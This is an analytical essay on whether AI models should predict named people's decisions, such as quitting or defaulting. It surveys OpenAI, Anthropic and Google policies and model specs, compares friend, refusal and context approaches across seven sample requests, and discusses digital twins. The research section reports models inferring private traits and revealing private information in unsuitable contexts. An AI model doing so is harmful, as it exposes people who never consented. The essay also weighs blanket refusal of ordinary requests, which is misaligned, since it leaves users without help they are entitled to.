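OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, name only one kind of prediction. Customers may not use personal traits or profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. This rule closely follows the ban in the EU's AI Act. Other rules could also cover predictions of people's choices. Customers may not profile people's private information without authorisation, and may never classify people by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data".

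Read literally, the last rule would forbid employers from ranking staff by how likely they are to resign, but it would also forbid most screening of job applicants. The same policies let customers automate important steps in employment and credit if a human reviews them, so OpenAI probably means something narrower. *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements*, OpenAI's help page for customers, describes forbidden social scores as those that lead to bad treatment that is either in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to the person's behaviour. On that reading, an employer could use a resignation score but a landlord couldn't.

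OpenAI also forbids customers to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Unlike the EU's ban, this rule isn't limited to biometric data, so it seems to cover a manager who asks whether an employee's emails sound unhappy. The rule doesn't mention asking whether the employee will resign, although a model would answer both questions from the same emails.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026, which rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", and care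 means attending to the circumstances of everyone affected. If a manager asks whether an employee will resign, human agency could favour the manager, while care could favour the employee. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models don't yet fully meet the new version.

Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), models had to refuse requests for private information about people even if it was somewhere online, so they could give a user the office number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal mobile number. But they could analyse material the user supplied, for example by summarising or classifying it, and had to assume the user had permission to share it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the current version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, so both rules probably survive in some form.

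Neither rule fits choice predictions well. A model can't disclose next year's resignation as a private fact, because the employee hasn't decided to resign yet. And a manager who pastes in her team's messages has supplied the material herself. OpenAI allowed such analysis on the grounds that a model adds little danger by reworking a text the user already has, but a prediction gives the manager something she didn't have.

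Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats some uses as high-risk in its *Usage Policy*, including ranking job candidates, changing someone's pay, evaluating a worker's behaviour and assessing creditworthiness. For these uses, a qualified person must review each recommendation and have the authority to change it, and the customer must tell the person concerned that AI was involved. The policy has been in force since 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It drops a limit in Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update*, which applied these requirements only to output that consumers see and so left out tools that only managers use.

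An employer that gave someone a raise because Claude expected him to leave would therefore have to tell him that AI had helped set his pay, but not that it had predicted his resignation. The policy is weaker before a decision. It exempts internal analysis that isn't the final recommendation, and its list of employment decisions doesn't include training. A manager could ask Claude who is likely to leave and then stop training that person without clearly triggering the high-risk rules.

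Another part of the policy might apply to her. Customers may not track people without their consent by monitoring their communications, and the ban extends to analysing messages collected earlier. They also may not score people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without their knowledge or consent. The policy allows tracking that people have agreed to, so an employer might reply that its staff agreed to monitoring in their contracts. The only kinds of forecasting the policy names are credit scoring, which it allows with review, and predictive policing, which it bans.

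Anthropic also published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, which describes the character and judgment it wants the model to have. The constitution lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the things Claude should weigh, but it has no specific rule on predicting people's decisions. Its most useful guidance here is that Claude, which usually can't verify who it is talking to, should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them.

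The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids customers to track or monitor people without their consent. It also requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment and finance. It doesn't mention predictions of behaviour, and none of these documents mentions predicting that someone will quit a job or turn one down.

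### What models do when people ask

The best-known tests of models on questions about real people cover existing traits rather than future decisions. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each writer, such as age, income and location. Someone who mentions waiting to make a "hook turn", for instance, probably lives in Melbourne. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The researchers worked out the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves, so the figure mainly shows how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers.

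Google's models declined about a tenth of the requests, and the other companies' models declined few or none. At that time, developers seem to have trained their models to avoid revealing private information but not to avoid inferring it.

In another 2023 study, *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time in contexts where people would not, and ChatGPT did so 57% of the time. Today's models are far more capable, which may help them judge such situations better but would also make their inferences more accurate.

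There is a little evidence on how models respond when asked to predict a decision. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether an unnamed saleswoman was likely to leave her job, both answered yes. A single question can't establish how often models answer such requests, and nobody could identify the woman. A proper test would ask the same question many times, changing one detail at a time, such as whether the person is named, whether the user is a friend or a manager, and whether the information came from a conversation or from private messages. The researchers would then count how often the model answered, refused or offered something else.

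### Three views on answering

People constantly guess what others will do, so one view is that a model should respond as a thoughtful friend would. If you asked a friend whether your colleague was about to quit, she would tell you what she thought and how sure she was, and might ask why you wanted to know. A model that refuses treats ordinary curiosity as a threat. Users who don't get an answer will still guess, and the model could improve their guesses by pointing out that most people stay in their jobs in any given year.

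The best objection to the friend view is that a friend answers a few people, whereas a model answers everyone who asks. Suppose a million managers each ask about one employee, and the model does as well as the score in the example firm, which flagged 70% of leavers and 20% of stayers. With 10% leaving, it would flag 250,000 people, 180,000 of whom were going to stay. If managers sidelined one in ten of the people flagged, 18,000 of those sidelined would have stayed. Managers probably ask mostly about people they already suspect of planning to leave, so more of the flags might be right, unless the suspicions came from prejudice.

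A friend's mistakes in predicting someone's decision affect only the people she knows. If a model wrongly predicts that parents of young children tend to quit, every employer that consults it gets the same bad advice, and an employee can't escape it by changing jobs.

Developers could train models to refuse to predict the choices of identified private people. This rule is simple to apply because the model doesn't have to judge anyone's motives. It also protects people who will never learn that somebody asked about them. It gives up little accurate information, since language models have shown little ability to tell what makes one person's behaviour differ from the average.

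Some of these predictions matter a great deal to the person asking. A woman who asks whether her violent former partner is likely to come to her house is asking for a prediction about a named private person's choice, and a model that refused would leave her less safe. Whether a request names the person is also a poor test for refusing it. A manager who writes "employee A" learns just as much from the answer, because she knows who A is. If the model refused to discuss unnamed people too, it could hardly give relationship advice, since advice on how to raise a problem with your sister depends on how she is likely to take it.

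On the context view, the model should decide by considering five things:

- who is asking;
- what power they hold over the person;
- where the information came from;
- what the user will do with the answer;
- whether the person could find out and object.

A model would give the woman asking about her former partner a careful answer because she needs it to protect herself, but it would not rank a manager's staff for her from their private messages. The context view is closest to the developers' own documents, in which they ask models to weigh the interests of everyone affected.

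Judging each case separately depends on facts that a model often can't check. A manager can claim to be a worried friend, and a man looking for a former partner who has fled can claim that he is the one in danger. The person whose decision is being predicted isn't there to correct the story. Judging case by case also gives up the main benefit of a simple rule, which is that outsiders can easily check whether the model follows it.

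Claude's constitution suggests considering everyone who might plausibly send a given request, which partly solves the problem that a model can't verify why someone is asking. Suppose 1,000 managers ask which of their staff will quit, 900 because they want to keep people and 100 because they want to push out anyone disloyal. A list of names gives the 100 what they need but helps the 900 less than they expect, because knowing who is likely to quit doesn't show who would stay for a raise. Advice on why people leave and how to ask staff about it helps the 900 and is of little use to the others, so the model doesn't need to know which kind of manager is asking.

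Offering general advice instead of a prediction works only when the advice is a good alternative. General advice about domestic violence would be a poor substitute for a woman who needs to know whether to leave home tonight, so the model has to accept some risk that the person asking is lying. The model will apply its developer's policy to millions of people, and a policy of refusing would fail many users in her position.

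### Seven requests

The three views disagree about only some requests.

| Request | Friend view | Refusal view | Context view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will I stick to my own plan? | Gives a frank estimate | Answers, since the user is the person predicted | Gives a frank estimate |
| Will my friend accept my invitation? | Guesses | Refuses | Guesses |
| Which of these ten employees will quit? | Names the likeliest, with doubts | Refuses | Gives a figure for the team and advice, but no names |
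| Will this applicant take a low offer? | Guesses | Refuses | Helps set the offer, but doesn't estimate the least she would take |
| Will this borrower default? | Guesses | Refuses | Checks the budget and refers the lender to a tested score |
| How will this senator vote? | Estimates | Answers, since she is a public figure | Estimates from her public record |
| What share of our staff will leave? | Estimates | Answers, since it concerns nobody in particular | Estimates, except for very small teams |

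When someone asks a model whether she will keep to her own plan, such as running three times a week, the objection that people are being predicted without their knowledge doesn't apply. An outside estimate may also be more accurate than her own. In a 2000 study by the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, 83% of students predicted that they would buy a flower at a charity event, but they thought only 56% of their fellow students would. Only 43% did. The main danger is that she will treat the estimate as settled. The model can reduce that danger by giving the success rate for people with similar plans and explaining what helped those who succeeded to keep going.

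A wrong guess about whether a friend will accept a dinner invitation does almost no harm, and a model that refused to make one would seem absurd. Supporters of the refusal view could make an exception for trivial matters, but they would then be judging requests by their stakes, as supporters of the context view recommend. A guess can still do a little harm if the user hears "probably not" and never sends the invitation. The model could suggest asking the friend in a way that makes it easy for her to say no.

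The manager with ten employees assumes that at least one of them will quit. If each has a 10% chance of leaving within the year, the probability that nobody leaves is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A model that always named somebody would therefore name only people who stay in about a third of such teams. Even with a score as good as the example firm's, the list would contain on average 1.8 people who stay and 0.7 who leave.

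The friend view is unclear here because it doesn't specify whose friend the model should be. A friend of the manager might name two people, while a friend of the employees would refuse to read their messages. Under the context view, the employees' position matters most, since the manager controls their pay and they don't know she is asking. The model could tell her that about one person in ten leaves each year, explain common reasons such as job dissatisfaction, and suggest talking to all ten about their workload and pay. It should be careful with summaries of the messages, because in a team of ten, "someone is worried about childcare" may identify one person.

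A recruiter who asks whether an applicant will accept $52,000 for a job budgeted at $60,000 is trying to find out how little she will take. If the model correctly predicts that she will accept, she loses $8,000 a year because she was predictable, like the nurse in the staffing app example. If the recruiter adds that the applicant is out of work and her visa is about to expire, he may also break OpenAI's rule against exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The model could instead tell him what similar jobs pay and how often candidates in general turn down offers below that level, so that he would make the same offer to anyone he chose. He could also ask her what she expects to earn.

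The applicant might ask the same model whether the company would raise its offer. The refusal view would allow an answer because a company isn't a private person, so the model would help her but not the recruiter. That may be fair when she has less bargaining power. But a café owner trying to hire a sought-after chef may have less bargaining power than the chef, and a rule based on privacy doesn't account for that.

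Lenders have the best reason to ask for a prediction about an individual, and Anthropic allows credit assessments with human review and disclosure. But a general chatbot is the wrong tool for estimating the probability of default, because nobody has checked its estimates against what similar borrowers went on to do. A score tested on past loans is better, and so is arithmetic on known facts. If a borrower earns £2,400 a month, already owes £1,900 in regular payments and would pay £350 on the new loan, she has £150 left, so a fall in income of just over 6% would leave her short. She can check and correct each of those numbers, which she can't do with a prediction. The arithmetic also shows how large a setback her household could survive, which is mostly what default depends on.

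The refusal view would let the model do the arithmetic for the lender but not estimate the risk. A user deciding whether to lend a cousin £500 is an easier case. The model can discuss whether the user could afford to lose the money and suggest writing down when the cousin should repay.

A senator's vote is a public act, and her constituents have a right to argue about it in advance. If she has voted with her party on 46 of the last 50 bills of the same kind, 92% is a reasonable starting estimate, which the model can adjust for what she has said about this one. She can also publicly defy the prediction. All three views therefore allow an answer, as long as the model uses her record and not, say, guesses about her health. Helping someone persuade her is different. In 2025, OpenAI barred its models from helping to manipulate the political views of particular people, so they should have refused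 a lobbyist who asked which of the senator's fears would change her vote.

An employer that asks what share of its workforce will leave can get most of what it needs for recruitment without singling anyone out. Both the context view and Anthropic's exemption for operations that don't concern a specific individual support answering. With 1,000 staff and a 10% leaving rate, the model might predict 100 departures and add that chance alone would usually put the total between about 81 and 119. The true uncertainty is greater because rates change. For example, resignations at the Royal Berkshire trust rose by 47% in two years. Forecasts for small teams need more care, since a forecast that two members of a team of three will leave is close to a prediction about each of them.

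### Controls on lasting models of a person

In all these cases the conversation ends once the model answers, but an organisation could instead keep a digital twin of someone and consult it repeatedly. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) considers models that represent a particular person's thinking, usually update as new data arrive, and either simulate that person or act for them. It calls a model built without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent a *shadow twin*. Its examples of possible uses include employers simulating whether a worker would resign, join a union or burn out.

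In one of their hypothetical cases, a clinic treating Diego for depression builds a twin from his therapy transcripts, prescriptions and sleep data, and tests treatment changes on the twin before trying them on him. The clinic means well, but an insurer could use the same twin to estimate whether Diego will keep up his treatment. His therapist might also come to see his disagreement as a symptom the twin had predicted. Diego would then be worse off than the student with her unfalsifiable score, because his objections would count as evidence for the prediction.

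Bonagiri and colleagues argue that existing law often steps in too late, because it regulates data and final decisions, while the harm can begin when somebody starts to trust a model's claims about a person. They would treat a twin as high-risk if it meets any of several conditions, such as use in employment or finance, use by an institution to learn about a person, or lack of meaningful consent. An employer's secret resignation twin would meet all three. They propose ten controls, eight of which bear on predictions:

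- separate permissions for collecting data, modelling the person, running simulations, acting on the results, sharing them and using them for anything new;
- contracts and technical limits that keep the twin to its agreed purpose;
- tests of whether it measures what it claims to, whether its probabilities are right, and whether it distorts its own future data;
- logs of the data, the model version, human approvals and any reliance on its output;
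- a way to dispute its claims;
- the power to pause, narrow or retire it;
- independent review of simulations that institutions run;
- the right to refuse a twin without losing access to work, education or care.

The other two mainly concern twins that act for people. One requires labels on a twin's messages and commitments, and the other limits how many powerful agents an institution can use.

The dispute proposal suits choice predictions better than the legal right to correct data. Bonagiri and colleagues think people should be able to challenge a twin without proving it false, for example by objecting that it is out of date or doesn't represent them. The student could do that in March. The paper doesn't settle who would decide these challenges, and an employer that judged complaints about its own twin would probably reject most of them. Separate permissions would also protect employees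 less than patients, since few employees feel free to refuse a request from their employer.

Bonagiri and colleagues don't make accuracy a condition for regulation. They point out that a twin that correctly identifies someone's weak points may be more dangerous than a poor one if its owner wants to manipulate that person. This answers the objection that today's twins are too inaccurate to matter. But the case for the controls rests on argument and invented examples, not on trials of whether they work. A hospital group could afford independent reviews and detailed logs, but a firm with 12 employees probably could not. Its manager could still build a rough shadow twin by pasting a colleague's messages into a chatbot. Only the developer could then impose any control, for instance by having the model ask where the messages came from.

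AI models could also help the person whose decision is being predicted. In *From Defense to Advocacy*, Wei, Carney and colleagues (2026) describe an "accuracy trap", in which people can correct facts about themselves but not the conclusions others draw from them. They propose software agents that would simulate what organisations could infer from a user's data, so that the user could hide that data or use it to their advantage. An employee might learn, for example, that his updated online CV and a run of sick days make him look likely to leave, and could then decide whether to raise the subject before his manager does.

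The idea is still a concept, and it has drawbacks. If many employees learned to hide the signs, the scores would become less accurate for everyone, including employees who would have got a raise because of them. The agent would also have to make the prediction that the employee fears, and whoever runs it would hold a copy. It also couldn't tell him his actual score, because the employer's model depends on the records of former staff, which the agent wouldn't have.
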